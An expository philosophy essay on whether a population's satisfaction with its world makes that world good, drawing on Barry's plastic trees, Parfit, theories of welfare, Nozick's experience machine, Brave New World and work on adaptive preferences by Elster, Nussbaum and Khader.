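# Whether a population's own satisfaction can certify its world as good

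## The claim, its steps and the standards in dispute

A population can be content with a world that people alive today would reject. Philosophers who write about duties to future generations often illustrate this with a case from the political theorist Brian Barry. In 1997 Barry imagined people who had learned to enjoy wholly artificial landscapes, with astroturf, plastic trees and electronic birds singing overhead. He could not accept that all was well with them, and thought something horrible must have happened to human beings if they did not miss real grass, trees and birds.

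In *Should Future Generations be content with Plastic Trees and Singing Electronic Birds?*, Zwarthoed describes a world in which nothing is wrong apart from the loss of plants and animals. Earlier generations irreversibly wiped them all out, perhaps while making life more comfortable. The sky, the soil and the seas remain. The inhabitants live at least as well materially as the Western middle and upper classes do now, and technology (artificial soil stabilisers, carbon sinks, synthetic proteins) replaces the functions of ecosystems. They get what they want as fully as they would have with living things around them, because growing up there has shaped what they want. Zwarthoed adds that the generation before them could even encourage this by cultivating a taste for the narrower world it was about to leave them.

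Real people might be less pliable than this. According to the biophilia hypothesis, humans are instinctively attracted to living things, which would limit how far an upbringing could remove that attraction. Zwarthoed thinks the evidence so far better supports the rival hypothesis that nature provokes fear, and she cites studies in which culture and education shape the taste for natural surroundings.

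The certification claim is that if a population is satisfied with its world, that world is good. If it is true, Barry's people live in a good world and his horror is misplaced. Some writers have come close to this claim. Martin Krieger guessed in 1973 that there was very little wrong with plastic trees, since society conditions the way people experience nature and could do so deliberately. Some readers thought Krieger was drawing out the implications of preference utilitarianism, the view that what matters is whether people get what they prefer. Others took the same conclusion as a reason to reject that view. The economist Robert Solow held in 1991 that the present generation owes future generations a general capacity to create well-being, but no particular natural resource. His view is narrower than the certification claim because it concerns only what one generation owes another, but it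 also implies that the forests are dispensable.

The claim matters most for a successor population, meaning beings who live after those now alive and whose existence or character depends on what people do now. In *Energy Policy and the Further Future*, Parfit pointed out that this dependence is ordinary. A couple who conceived some months later would have a different child, and any large policy alters whom people marry and when they conceive. Parfit remarks that the British miners' strike of 1974, which closed television down an hour early each night, affected the timing of thousands of conceptions. He argued that two centuries after a choice between two energy policies, there would plausibly be nobody alive who would have been born whichever policy was chosen. A generation that chooses a policy therefore also determines, without knowing who they will be, which people will later judge it.

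### The argument in four steps

Written out in full, the argument from contentment to value runs as follows.

1. The members of the population are satisfied with their world.
2. Whoever is satisfied is well off.
3. A world whose members are well off is good.
4. A world at least as satisfied as its alternative is at least as good, so a move to it loses nothing.

Step 1 is a factual claim about minds, but "satisfied" is ambiguous. It can mean that people feel content or that the world is the way they want it to be. The two usually go together, but a person can get exactly what she wanted and feel little about it.

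Step 2 concerns welfare, or how well a life goes for the one living it. Theories of welfare differ on this step, and some philosophers reject it. In *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare*, Hausman (2012) denies that getting what one prefers constitutes well-being, even when the preferences are informed and rational.

Step 3 moves from welfare to the value of a world, which is how good a state of affairs is overall. In *Population axiology*, Greaves distinguishes between one state of affairs being better than another for a particular individual and its being better overall. Step 3 follows easily for anyone who accepts welfarism, which the introductory survey *Population Ethics* defines as the view that well-being is the only value. Others need a further argument. Almost everyone who writes about the value of populations describes a world only by how many people live in it and how well off each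 of them is, which Greaves presents as a working method. Desert, shared culture and other things may matter in their own right, and writers set them aside by supposing that the worlds they compare do not differ in them. Barry's case does not fit this supposition, at least for anyone who thinks that living nature matters apart from its benefits to people, because one world has forests and the other has none. Comparing the two by welfare alone assumes step 3.

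Step 4 compares two worlds, but the first three steps show at most that one world is good, and a good world can still be worse than the one it displaced. In Parfit's example of Depletion, a community uses up certain resources, which makes life slightly better for two centuries and then much worse, though still well worth living. Nobody alive in that later period can complain that the policy made things worse for them, because they would never have existed under the alternative. Parfit still counts their lower quality of life as a bad effect. He proposes that, where the same number of people would live either way, it is bad if those who live are worse off than those who would have lived instead. He concedes that he has not explained why this principle should carry weight, and that some people he knows do not share his intuition. Anyone who does share it has to grant that a later population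 can have lives worth living, and no grievance, in a world that is worse than it could have been.

The phrase "at least as satisfied" also leaves open how the number of people should count. Population ethics, the field that compares worlds with different people or different numbers of people, offers several answers, three of which are basic here. On the total view, a population is better the greater its sum of welfare, and on the average view, the greater its welfare per person. On a critical-level view, each additional person makes the world better to the extent that her welfare exceeds some fixed level, and worse if it falls below that level. With N people at an average welfare of Q and a critical level of α, the three values are N × Q, Q and N × (Q − α). The total view needs a zero point on the welfare scale, which its users generally place where a life becomes worth living.

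An example from *Population Ethics* shows how the views differ. World A has 100 people at welfare 10, and world B has 200 people at welfare 5. The total view ranks them as equal, at 1,000 units each. The average view puts A ahead, 10 to 5. A critical level of 2 also puts A ahead, 800 to 600. When two worlds have the same number of people, all three views put the one with the higher average ahead.

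### Three roles for satisfaction

People who cite a population's satisfaction in favour of its world can mean different things by it. Some mean that the world's goodness consists entirely in that satisfaction (the constitutive role). Others treat satisfaction as evidence of some other good that it usually accompanies (the evidence role). Still others mean that the inhabitants should have the final say about their own world, whether or not they judge it correctly (the authority role).

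Hausman rejects the constitutive role but keeps the evidence role. He thinks the theory that well-being consists in satisfying preferences is untenable, though welfare economists seem to need it. In *Preferences in Welfare Economics* (2012), he argues that they need no theory of welfare, because the satisfaction of preferences can be evidence of well-being whichever theory is correct. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein makes a similar argument about public policy. In *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves* (2017), he treats welfare as the aim and people's own judgements as a good if imperfect test of whether a policy promotes it.

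The distinction between the two roles matters a great deal when somebody has produced the satisfaction on purpose. In the constitutive role, the origin of the satisfaction is irrelevant, so contentment from careful schooling counts as much as contentment from a good harvest. The origin may be decisive in the evidence role, because if people would have been content with any world, an observer can learn nothing from their contentment about the one they have.

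The authority role appears in Barry's own discussion. He thought it would be presumptuous and unfair for the present generation to pre-empt the choices of future people. Zwarthoed explains the unfairness as a failure to respect their rational capacities to choose, examine and revise a conception of the good life. This is a serious consideration, but it bears on who may decide. A patient is entitled to refuse an operation, but her refusal does not make her healthier. Likewise, a population might be entitled to run its world as it likes while being wrong about how good that world is. Someone who first argues "they are satisfied, so they are well off" and then, when questioned, replies "who are we to tell them otherwise?" has moved to the authority role, and the reply does not support step 2 or step 3. It is also hard to see how authority works before the population exists, when the decision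 is partly about which people will exist to exercise it.

### Three standards

Even if satisfaction is relevant, the question remains whose values should settle how good the world is. Barry contrasted two answers. The present generation could try to secure for its descendants a chance to live "a good life as we conceive it", or it could try to secure lives that are good by the descendants' own conception. The first follows the present standard, which is to judge a future world by the values people hold today. The second follows the own-lights standard, which is to judge a world by the values of those who live in it.

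Barry saw problems with both standards. Applying today's conception of a good life is difficult because people disagree about what such a life involves and how far other species are essential to it, and because doing so might pre-empt later choices. The own-lights standard avoids these difficulties but would again permit a world with plastic trees, because people whose conception of the good life grows out of what they inherit will be content with almost any inheritance. Barry suggested leaving future people's options open, and Zwarthoed develops this idea using Joseph Raz's account of autonomy, which holds that a person needs options varied enough to exercise all the capacities that humans have an innate drive to exercise, such as moving about, using the senses and engaging the imagination. She argues that contact with living things may be necessary to develop these capacities fully. If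 so, a world without living things would be inadequate for its people even if they wanted nothing else. She acknowledges that the empirical support is modest. Researchers have compared people who see more of nature with people who see less, but nobody has studied a population that sees none. She also considers only wrongs done to persons, not whether the treeless world is worse in itself.

A reflective standard judges a world by the values someone would hold with full information and after careful thought. The idea comes up in Sunstein's discussion of nudges, which are policies such as reminders, warnings and default rules that steer people's choices without removing any options. He and the economist Richard Thaler proposed that nudges should make people better off "as judged by themselves". Sunstein asks whether that phrase refers to people's actual judgements, which may be ignorant or biased,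 or to the judgements they would make with all the relevant information and no bias.

It might also refer to their judgements before the nudge or after it. One of Sunstein's characters, Jonathan, likes to talk on his phone while driving until vivid warnings lead him to stop. He now cannot imagine why anyone would do it. Most people would trust his later judgement over his earlier one, but successful indoctrination would also produce approval afterwards. Sunstein recalls the end of Orwell's *1984*, where the broken hero loves Big Brother. *Nudging for changing selves* (Pettigrew 2022) takes up a related worry from L. A. Paul and Sunstein: when a nudge leads to an experience that changes a person's values, she may approve of the nudge afterwards only because her values have changed. Unlike Jonathan, a population that has been content from the start has no earlier, different judgement to consult.

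### Worlds H and C

Another of Sunstein's examples is closer to the problem of whole populations. Mary's health insurer enrols her automatically in a Bronze plan, which is cheap and covers less. She prefers Bronze and has no interest in switching. In a parallel world she is enrolled in a Gold plan, which costs more and covers more, and there she prefers Gold. She seems to have had no preference beforehand, so either plan leaves her better off as judged by herself, and the test gives no basis for choosing between them. Sunstein thinks such a case requires a direct inquiry into welfare. He says the test is still useful because it rules out any plan that Mary would end up disliking.

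Two imaginary worlds extend Mary's situation to whole populations. World H contains people like those alive today, while World C contains people whose parents, teachers or makers shaped them to be content with that world. The people in World C could be human descendants with an unusual upbringing or, as in some proposals for humanity's future, artificial minds. The two populations are the same size, so the total, average and critical-level views all rank the worlds the same way. Each population knows what both worlds are like and rates them on a ten-point scale.

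| | Rating of world H | Rating of world C |
|---|---|---|
| H's people | 8 | 3 |
| C's people | 4 | 9 |

The best-known scale of this sort is the Cantril ladder. As Our World in Data describes it, respondents picture a ladder with the best possible life for them at 10 and the worst at 0, then place their current lives on it. The Gallup World Poll typically surveys more than 100,000 people in over 140 countries each year, and the World Happiness Report ranks countries by the answers to the ladder question. The ratings of H and C differ from the ladder because each population also has to rate a world it does not live in.

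The people of H and C each rate their own world five points above the other. Both worlds are therefore self-approving, meaning that their own inhabitants prefer them to the alternative. By the own-lights standard, each world is good when its own people judge it. C scores only 3 by the present standard, which uses today's values, because H's people hold those values. The table has no row for the reflective standard because the example doesn't specify what either population would think after full information and careful thought.

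## Whether satisfied people are thereby well off

Step 2 of the argument is that whoever is satisfied is well off. A person can be satisfied in the sense that she feels content, has the world as she wants it, or judges her life to be good. In *Life satisfaction and its discontents* (2025), the Happier Lives Institute, a research organisation that studies well-being, divides mental states into three kinds that roughly match these senses: affective states, which involve pleasant or unpleasant feeling; conative states, which involve desire; and cognitive states, which involve reasoning. Philosophers have long had theories of welfare based on feeling and on desire, but the institute thinks they have neglected the corresponding theory based on judgement.

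### Feeling, wanting and judging

A person can be satisfied in one of these three senses, such as feeling good, without being satisfied in the other two. Suppose a retired surgeon lives by the sea and enjoys nearly every day. When a friend asks about his life as a whole, he says he wasted it. He most wants to reconcile with his daughter, who will not speak to him.

Suppose a botanist gives the seeds of a dying species to a stranger emigrating overseas, and wants most of all for a grove to grow from them. One does grow, but she never hears of it and remains gloomy, convinced that her work came to nothing. Her desire is satisfied all the same. As Van Weelden (2018) explains in *On Two Interpretations of the Desire-Satisfaction Theory of Prudential Value*, all it takes for a desire to be satisfied is that someone desires a thing and that thing is the case. She doesn't need to feel anything or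 know about the grove.

A person can be satisfied with her life without feeling happy. A nurse in a field hospital may be exhausted and sad for most of the year, while the war she wants to end goes on, and still consider hers a good life and rate it nine out of ten. Surveys usually measure this kind of satisfaction, with a question such as "Overall, how satisfied are you with your life, nowadays?" Researchers often call the answers "happiness", which the Happier Lives Institute considers unhelpful because in ordinary speech happiness is a feeling.

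The nurse might add that the world around her is terrible, so judging one's life is also different from judging one's world. This difference matters for the ratings of worlds H and C. C's people gave their world a 9, but a person can approve of her world while her own life goes badly, like a dying revolutionary who sees that her side has won. To support a conclusion about welfare, the argument needs people who are satisfied with their own lives.

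### What the theories of welfare require

Hedonists hold that pleasure is the only thing good for a person in itself, and pain the only thing bad. Hedonism is the best-known of the mental-state theories, which hold that nothing can be good or bad for someone unless it affects her consciousness. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, a hedonist can agree that winning a Nobel Prize improves a life, but only because of effects such as the pleasure it causes. Hedonism implies that the surgeon is doing well and the nurse badly, and that a population whose members feel good nearly all the time is well off, wherever the feeling comes from.

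Desire theorists hold that a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants. On the simplest version, which counts every desire she actually has, the botanist's life went better than she knew. In Van Weelden's example, Ronnie wants to dance. On the reading Van Weelden prefers, what is good for Ronnie is the dancing itself, so a person's good can lie entirely outside his mind. A desire theorist therefore can't rely on a population's feeling of contentment alone, and also has to check whether the world is as its members want it to be. One variant requires only that people believe they have what they want, but that is a mental-state theory. Other desire theorists exclude some desires, such as those that people have scaled down because of hardship.

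On a simple life-satisfaction theory, anyone who judges her life to be good is well off. The best-known version, in Sumner's *Welfare, Happiness, and Ethics* (1996), is more demanding. Sumner rejects hedonism, desire theories and objective theories, and connects welfare with happiness, understood as satisfaction with one's life. He requires this happiness to be authentic, meaning informed and autonomous. A person's ignorance makes her happiness uninformed only if learning the truth would change how she regards her life, because Sumner thinks it is for her to decide how much her ignorance matters. Her happiness is autonomous only if she judges her life by her own standards, not ones instilled by indoctrination or similar means.

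Objective-list theorists hold that certain things, typically including knowledge, friendship, achievement and pleasure, are good for a person whether or not she wants or enjoys them. Sumner argued that no such standard could be a standard of welfare. As Badhwar describes his argument in *Happiness*, the standard would have to appeal either to what is good for the person, which is circular, or to moral or other excellence, which is a different kind of value from welfare. She replies that neither half of the argument works. Kraut (2013), in *Human Diversity and the Nature of Well-Being*, also defends the possibility of a list. He rejects Sumner's requirement that a theory of well-being not rate some kinds of human life as richer in welfare than others, but agrees with Sumner that many kinds of life are good for people.

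Step 2 is therefore true as it stands on three theories, but "satisfied" has a different meaning in each. For hedonists, feeling good is enough to be well off. For desire theorists who count all desires, getting what one wants is enough, and for simple life-satisfaction theorists, judging one's life favourably is enough. Sumner also requires the judgement to be informed and autonomous. List theorists hold that no kind of satisfaction is enough, though pleasure may be one of the goods on their list. Someone who uses a life-satisfaction survey as evidence for step 1 and then defends step 2 as a hedonist has changed the meaning of "satisfied" between the steps.

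### A population in the tank

The standard test of hedonism is a thought experiment from the philosopher Robert Nozick's *The Experience Machine* (1974). Nozick imagined a machine that could stimulate a person's brain so that she would think and feel she was writing a great novel or making a friend, while she was unknowingly floating in a tank with electrodes attached. He expected people to refuse to plug in, for three reasons. They want to do certain things, not just experience doing them. They want to be a certain sort of person, and someone who has floated in a tank for years is neither brave nor kind. And they want contact with a reality that people did not make. Nozick then imagined machines to supply what was missing, including one that would turn a person into whoever she wished to be and another that would produce in the world any result she would have produced. He was most disturbed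 that all these machines would live people's lives for them.

In 1989 Robert Nozick returned to his experience machine and added a case without any technology. He argued that parents would not want their child to have a life of great satisfactions that all depended on deceptions the child would never detect, such as critics who pretend to admire his work and a partner who is secretly unfaithful. The child enjoys the admiration and the fidelity because he thinks they are real, and he wants them to be real. Shelly Kagan later made a similar point with a businessman who is happy because he believes his family loves him and his colleagues respect him, when they are all deceiving him for personal gain.

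Nozick also considered a version for a whole population, in which everyone floats in one tank and the machine gives each person a matching part of the same illusion. He found this less objectionable than a solitary illusion, but still objectionable. In a survey, these people would report being cheerful and pleased with their lives, and no neighbour could contradict them. Some of what they value may even be real. If the machine relays what each person says to the others, the people they meet are real, and if they discovered the tank, a friendship might keep more of its value than a climb up an imaginary mountain.

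Hedonists must say that people in the tank are as well off as people who have the same experiences outside. Desire theorists usually say they are worse off, because they want to climb mountains and never do. But a population raised in the tank might come to care only about how things feel, and desire theorists would then have to agree with hedonists. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that desire theorists already have this difficulty with the minority of people today who would like to plug in, since desire theories imply that their lives would go better inside. Bramble's *The Experience Machine* (2016) also questions the usual view that the machine is a problem for hedonism but not for desire theories. Nozick held that a connection to reality is important whether or not anyone desires it, and that people desire it because it is important. On his view, the tank population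 lacks something important even if none of its members would miss it.

### Whether to trust the reaction

Most people's refusal to plug in to Nozick's experience machine does not by itself prove that reality is good for them, because most people might care about something that has no value. A better argument is that the best explanation for so many people caring about living in reality is that it matters to a person's welfare. Hedonists reply that there are better explanations of the refusal. In *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, Weijers argued for one of them, status quo bias, an irrational preference for things to stay as they are. People may also doubt that the machine would work or worry about leaving their families, although Nozick told readers to set such concerns aside.

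One way to test for status quo bias is to reverse the choice. In a 2010 study, Felipe De Brigard asked students to imagine that they had been living in a machine all along and could now leave it. When the life outside was in a maximum-security prison, 87% preferred to stay in the machine. When it was life as a millionaire in Monaco, 50% did. The study is sometimes quoted as showing that only 13% choose reality once they are already inside, a figure that comes from the prison version. Each version had only 24 students. The reversal also makes the machine the status quo, so any bias favours staying in it. In *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), De Brigard still holds that status quo bias and aversion to risk may account for people's reluctance to plug in.

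In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2013), Weijers tried to remove the bias in both directions. He gave first-year students one of seven scenarios. Of the 79 who read Nozick's own version, 66 (84%) chose reality. A similar-sized group read about a stranger, Boris, who has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, unaware of the switches, and had most of his enjoyable experiences in the machine. About 55% thought the machine would be the best choice for Boris. Weijers concluded that the less biased scenario gives no strong evidence for or against mental-state theories. In the slides for a 2018 workshop, *Experience Machine Experiments*, he attributed 16 of the 40 percentage points by which acceptance rose between the two versions to removing irrelevant features of the story, 12 to choosing for a stranger, and 12 to neutralising the status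 quo. On these figures, status quo bias explains at most part of why people refuse Nozick's offer.

The Boris scenario has another weakness as a test of hedonism. Life in the machine is much more enjoyable than Boris's real life, so a student could think that reality is good for people and still recommend the machine because the large gain in pleasure outweighs it. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, calls this view pleasure-weighted non-hedonism. He rewrote the scenario so that Boris would be equally happy either way and gave it to 81 people recruited online. Of these, 73 (90%) chose real life. The other eight chose the machine, but seven of them gave explanations showing that they had ticked the wrong box or thought the machine safer or more pleasant.

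Critics have objected that Rowland's participants could not answer that the two lives were equally good, as a convinced hedonist would. Rowland replies that they had to explain their choices, and that only one of the 73 wrote that it made no difference. A stronger objection is that participants in his version gave up no pleasure by choosing reality. Even someone who is almost certain that only pleasure matters has reason to choose the real life when pleasure is equal, in case that view is wrong. The result therefore shows that people give reality some weight, but not how much. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer add that people comparing otherwise identical lives may be responding to the good that a real life does for others, which is a moral matter and not part of the person's own welfare.

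Philosophers are more opposed to the machine than most of these participants. In the 2020 survey reported in PhilPeople's *Survey Results*, 77% of the 1,642 philosophers who answered the question said they would not enter, and 13% said they would. Their training probably does not make their reaction more reliable. Guido Löhr found in 2018 that philosophers were only slightly more consistent than other people across versions of the story, and that 46% of the philosophers who chose reality had ignored or embellished part of it, compared with 39% of laypeople.

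The closest thing to a test on a whole population is in Weijers's workshop slides. Of 140 Americans recruited online, 42% thought it would be best for them to accept a permanent place in a machine. He told another 101 that all their family and friends had already entered machines of their own, and 68% of this group would accept. Weijers infers that reality is worth much less to people without the relationships they have in it. That is plausible, but it is compatible with reality being good for them, since a participant who stayed out would have to live without her family and friends. Each machine also served only one person, whereas the people in Nozick's shared tank have the same illusion.

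Together, the experiments give some support to the view that contentment matters a great deal for welfare, but little to the view that it is all that matters. A deluded but blissful population might be better off than a clear-sighted and miserable one. But if contact with reality matters at all, step 2 is too strong, because two equally contented populations could differ in how well off they are.

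### Brave New World

The people in Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World* (1932) really do their jobs, play their games and sleep with one another, but they have been conditioned to be content. Technicians grow them in bottles and sort them into castes, starving the lowest of oxygen before birth so that they will be content with simple work. Nurses give babies of one lower caste electric shocks when they crawl towards books and flowers, to make them grow up disliking both. People treat any remaining unhappiness with soma, a drug that produces bliss without a hangover. When Lenina remarks that everybody is happy now, she is repeating words she heard a hundred and fifty times every night for twelve years.

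A few characters in *Brave New World* are restless, and the authorities send the most restless to islands. Everyone else seems to be satisfied in all three senses. They feel good. As Mustapha Mond, one of the rulers, boasts, they get what they want and never want what they cannot have. They would also say that their lives are good, except perhaps the lowest caste, whose members may be unable to judge a life as a whole. Hedonists, desire theorists who count all desires, and simple life-satisfaction theorists must therefore accept that most of these people are well off.

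Sumner can object that the happiness of Mond's subjects is not autonomous. His requirement of information adds little to this objection, because it depends on how people would react to learning more. Mond thinks his subjects could not even understand *Othello*. If someone explained what their rulers had taken away, they would judge the loss by the values that the nurses and the night-time recordings gave them, and most would probably not mind. A list theorist can object more directly that these people have pleasure and comfort but little knowledge, little lasting love and hardly any achievement. Mond himself admits that his society has given up art and science for the sake of happiness.

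Hedonists can question this reaction as they questioned the reaction to the machine. Readers see the society largely through John, an outsider who grew up reading Shakespeare and is wretched there, and they may be imagining how wretched they would be themselves. They may also be angry about the castes, which could be unjust even if every member is well off. But neither doubts about the technology nor fear of living in an illusion can explain the reaction. When Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven replaced Nozick's machine with a pill that, like soma, changes how people feel without replacing the world around them, the share of participants who chose pleasure rose from 29% to 53%. Some of the resistance to the machine therefore seems to be about illusion, and anyone who condemns Huxley's society needs a different objection.

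### Three ways for contented people to be wrong

The people in the shared tank are wrong about the facts, and Huxley's people, if their critics are right, are wrong about what is worth wanting. People can also be wrong about their own feelings. In a community that treats cheerfulness as a duty, members might say they are happy and sincerely believe it, even though they sleep badly, snap at their children and feel low most evenings, because they have learned not to notice.

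Theories of welfare differ on whether a false belief makes people worse off than they think they are. Anyone can recognize that the belief is false, whichever theory they hold.

| Theory | Wrong about the facts | Wrong about their own feelings | Wrong about what is worth wanting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | Not unless it changes how they feel | Yes | Only if other wants would bring more pleasure |
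| Desire theory, all desires counted | Yes, where they want the facts to be otherwise | Yes, if they want to feel good | No |
| Simple life-satisfaction theory | No | No | No |
| Sumner's theory | Yes, if learning the truth would change their view of their lives | Yes, on the same condition | Only if the values are not their own |
| Objective-list theory | Yes, if knowledge or real relationships are on the list | Yes, if pleasure is on the list | Yes |

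The cheerful community is an awkward case for a simple life-satisfaction theory. Its members think their lives are good, and on that theory nothing else matters, so their low evenings do not make them any worse off. A hedonist would judge their well-being by the low evenings, not by their opinion of their lives.

Hedonists have the opposite difficulty with the tank, and some have tried to avoid it by changing the theory. The philosopher Fred Feldman has proposed a form of hedonism that adjusts the value of a pleasure according to whether the thing a person takes pleasure in is true. Such a hedonist can say that the businessman is worse off than he believes, but must give up the idea that only the feeling matters.

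The error about what is worth wanting is the hardest to accommodate. Suppose a man with every opportunity, full information and no history of indoctrination decides to spend his life counting the tiles in public buildings, and is delighted with it. Sumner has no grounds for saying that the man is mistaken. Bognar (2010) argues in *Authentic Happiness* that the way Sumner sets out his conditions leads him to an extreme subjectivism. Desire theorists can go a little further if they count only the desires a person would have if fully informed and after careful thought, but the tile-counter's desire might pass that test too. List theorists can say that his life lacks important goods, but they must then defend their list to a man who has considered it and wants nothing on it.

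The people of world C avoid the first error, because the example stipulates that they know what both worlds are like. Their rating of 9 does not show whether they avoid the second, because it is a judgement about a world, not a record of their day-to-day feelings. If they feel as content as they believe, and their lives are as they want them, hedonists, simple desire theorists and simple life-satisfaction theorists should accept that they are well off. Sumner would still ask whether their makers left them with values of their own, and a list theorist would ask what their lives contain.

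## Preferences that adapt to what is available

People often stop wanting what they cannot have. A clerk who misses a promotion may decide that he never cared for management. He is then more satisfied, although his position has not improved. Philosophers call his new preference adaptive, because the options open to him shaped it.

"Sour grapes", an essay by the social theorist Jon Elster in *Utilitarianism and beyond* (Sen and Williams, 1982), gave the idea much of its present form. Elster asked why satisfying people's wants should be the criterion of justice and social choice when those wants may have adjusted to what people can get.

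### The fox and the grapes

In the fable, a fox cannot reach some grapes and decides they are sour. A utilitarian who counts only the satisfaction of preferences would see no loss in keeping the grapes from the fox, since he does not want them. But the fox thinks they are sour only because he is convinced he will never have them. Citing his preference to justify his exclusion is therefore circular, because the exclusion produced the preference.

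In Elster's account, the fox wants the grapes but finds that he cannot have them. Wanting something out of reach is unpleasant, and the tension changes his wants in a way that relieves it. Elster compares this with what the psychologist Leon Festinger called the reduction of cognitive dissonance, a tendency to remove uncomfortable conflicts among one's own attitudes. The fox never decides to change and does not notice that he has. Elster says the process takes place "behind my back" and works like a drive, without intention.

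A Stoic or a Buddhist may do deliberately what the fox does without realizing it. She notices that she is frustrated, understands why, and sets out to change her wants so that she can fulfil more of them. Elster calls this character planning. It begins from a second-order desire, a desire about what to desire, and he thinks the resulting wants can be autonomous, unlike the fox's. He admits that he cannot define autonomy. He can list many processes that undermine it, but he does not claim that every want free of them is autonomous.

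Character planning and adaptation can also lead to different results. Someone who plans her character can match her wants exactly to her possibilities, while adaptation tends to leave people meeker than their situation requires. Adaptation usually works by belittling whatever is out of reach, whereas a planner tries to appreciate what she has. In Elster's example, a man in an imperfect marriage can dwell on the defects of the women who rejected him or cultivate the good points of the one who accepted him. Elster thinks that in most cases only the actual history of a preference reveals which process produced it.

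Elster separates adaptation from three things that resemble it. The first is deliberately restricting one's own options, as when people marry partly to make it harder to leave each other on a whim. They restrict their options because of what they already want, so the restriction does not explain the want. The second is manipulation, which comes from outside the person, as when rulers try to make their subjects content with little. Elster thinks that subjects usually become content because constant frustration would be intolerable to them, however convenient their contentment is for the rulers. The third is wishful thinking, which changes a person's view of the facts but not his values. A clerk who says that his superiors fear his ability is thinking wishfully. He would have adapted if he had said instead that the top job is not worth having.

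### Telling adaptation from learning

A change of preference that follows a change of circumstances is not always suspect. Elster considers a farm labourer who is reluctant to move to the city for a higher wage. Amartya Sen, the economist and philosopher, had suggested that this reluctance might deserve less weight if the labourer's tastes were likely to change once he moved. Elster replies that it depends on whether they would change because he learned what city life is like or merely because he got used to it.

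Elster's test is to imagine sending the labourer back to the countryside. If he has only adapted, he will adapt again and prefer the countryside, but if he has learned something, returning will not by itself restore his old preference. The test is rough, since addictions can also be irreversible and further learning can undo earlier learning. Elster would give more weight to the preferences of people who have tried both lives than to those of people who have tried only one. But if each place makes its residents prefer it, we can't use their preferences to decide where the labourer should live.

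Another test is whether the person could do otherwise. Someone who wants to do something, and knows she is free to do it or not, cannot have come to want it out of necessity. A nun who knows she could leave her convent tomorrow has not adapted to confinement, though something else may have led her there. Wanting many things she cannot have is also evidence that a person's preferences are not adaptive, because it suggests that her wants do not generally adjust to what is available.

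Elster's third test compares a person's rankings under different sets of options. If her preferences are autonomous, she should never strictly prefer x to y under one set and strictly prefer y to x under another. A change of set may turn a strict preference into indifference, or indifference into a strict preference. But a fox who used to prefer raspberries to strawberries has no reason to reverse that preference when he gives up on grapes.

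Elster gives an example of preferences flipping. A free civilian ranks being free first, being a prisoner in a concentration camp second and being a guard there last. Once inside the camp, he comes to rank being a guard first, being free second and being a prisoner last. If he had instead become indifferent between freedom and imprisonment, and still ranked being a guard below both, Elster would have credited him with truly Stoic self-mastery.

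### Satisfaction at the expense of autonomy

Elster applies these ideas to the Industrial Revolution in Britain. He supposes that village life could satisfy villagers' wants, and that industry raised their wants faster than it raised their ability to satisfy them. The following invented numbers for total satisfaction fit his description.

| | Village life | Early industry | Richer industry |
|---|---|---|---|
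| With the wants of villagers | 10 | 6 | 5 |
| With the wants of industrial workers | 3 | 7 | 9 |

The villagers already live in the one of the three worlds that they like best. The workers live under early industry and long for something richer, so they are less satisfied than the villagers were, but they would be miserable if they went back. An ordinal utilitarian, who uses only people's rankings, can recommend neither village life nor early industry over the other, because each produces people who prefer it. A cardinal utilitarian, who adds up amounts of satisfaction, must favour village life, where the total is 10, over early industry, where it is 7.

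Elster finds the cardinal verdict unacceptable. In his view, the villagers were content because they had adapted, and the workers became frustrated as they were freed from that adaptation. He denies that even the smallest loss of welfare always outweighs the largest gain in autonomy. He concedes, however, that some of the workers' frustration may have come from unrealistic hopes rather than more ambitious wants, and that a utilitarian could reasonably discount frustration based on irrational beliefs.

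In this example Elster grants that the villagers had more welfare. His objection therefore applies to step 3, from well-off people to a good world, but not to step 2, from satisfied people to well-off people. An opponent of step 2 has to show that a person whose wants have shrunk is worse off than her satisfaction suggests.

### Learning to want little

Sen helped found the capability approach, which assesses people's lives by what they are able to do and be. Ingrid Robeyns, in LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, quotes his description of a person who is undernourished, unsheltered and ill, but still high on the scale of happiness or desire-fulfilment because she has learned to have "realistic" desires and to enjoy "small mercies". Two women may be equally satisfied when only one has enough to eat. Anyone who thinks the hungry woman is worse off must also think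 that welfare depends on something besides satisfaction. In their introduction, Sen and Williams point out that a thing may be valuable even if nobody desires it. Under a severely oppressive regime, a person may lack the courage to desire freedom, or may have too little experience of it to think of wanting it.

Nussbaum (2001), in *Adaptive preferences and women's options*, argues that some existing preferences are a bad basis for social policy. One of her examples is Jayamma, who carried bricks at a kiln in the Indian state of Kerala for decades. The kiln paid women less than men for heavier work and did not promote them. Jayamma did not protest and seemed to regard this as the way things were. Nussbaum thinks a theory that takes people's preferences as given has no grounds for criticising such an arrangement if the women accept it.

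Nussbaum's alternative is a list of central capabilities that every society should secure for its members, including health, bodily integrity and control over one's surroundings. She acknowledges that the list contains things many women have not wanted for themselves. She tries to limit the paternalism by making capability the political goal, so a government should make sure that Jayamma could train for a better job but should not make her take one.

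Serene Khader, a philosopher who works on development and gender, defines adaptive preferences without relying on Elster's psychology. As Robeyns reports it, a preference is adaptive if it is inconsistent with the person's basic flourishing, she formed it in circumstances that were not conducive to that flourishing, and people do not think that a person would have formed it in circumstances that were. Khader leaves flourishing somewhat vague, but keeps to the basics because people from different cultures agree more about those.

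Khader's and Elster's definitions cover different cases. Suppose that a woman in a poor village eats only after her husband and sons have finished, because she has thought about it and believes that a good wife should. Her preference is adaptive in Khader's sense if it leaves her malnourished and no one would expect her to hold it had she grown up with enough food and equal standing. It is not adaptive in Elster's sense, because no unconscious process produced it. A fox with plenty to eat who turns against some grapes he can't reach has adapted in Elster's sense but not in Khader's, because he can flourish without them.

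Khader also has a practical reason for leaving autonomy out of the definition. If aid workers think poor women's choices are not really their own, they may stop listening to what the women say. She recommends that an aid worker who suspects an adaptive preference first find out how it affects the woman's basic flourishing, and then work out with her what to do. Khader assumes that people generally want to flourish, so the aid worker can expect some common ground.

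### The argument against own-lights welfare

The argument from adaptive preference against judging a person's welfare by her own lights can be set out in three premises and a conclusion.

1. Some people in bad conditions prefer those conditions to better ones.
2. They prefer them because their preferences have adapted to what was available.
3. Satisfying a preference that arose in this way does not make a person well off.
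4. Therefore, a person can have what she prefers without being well off.

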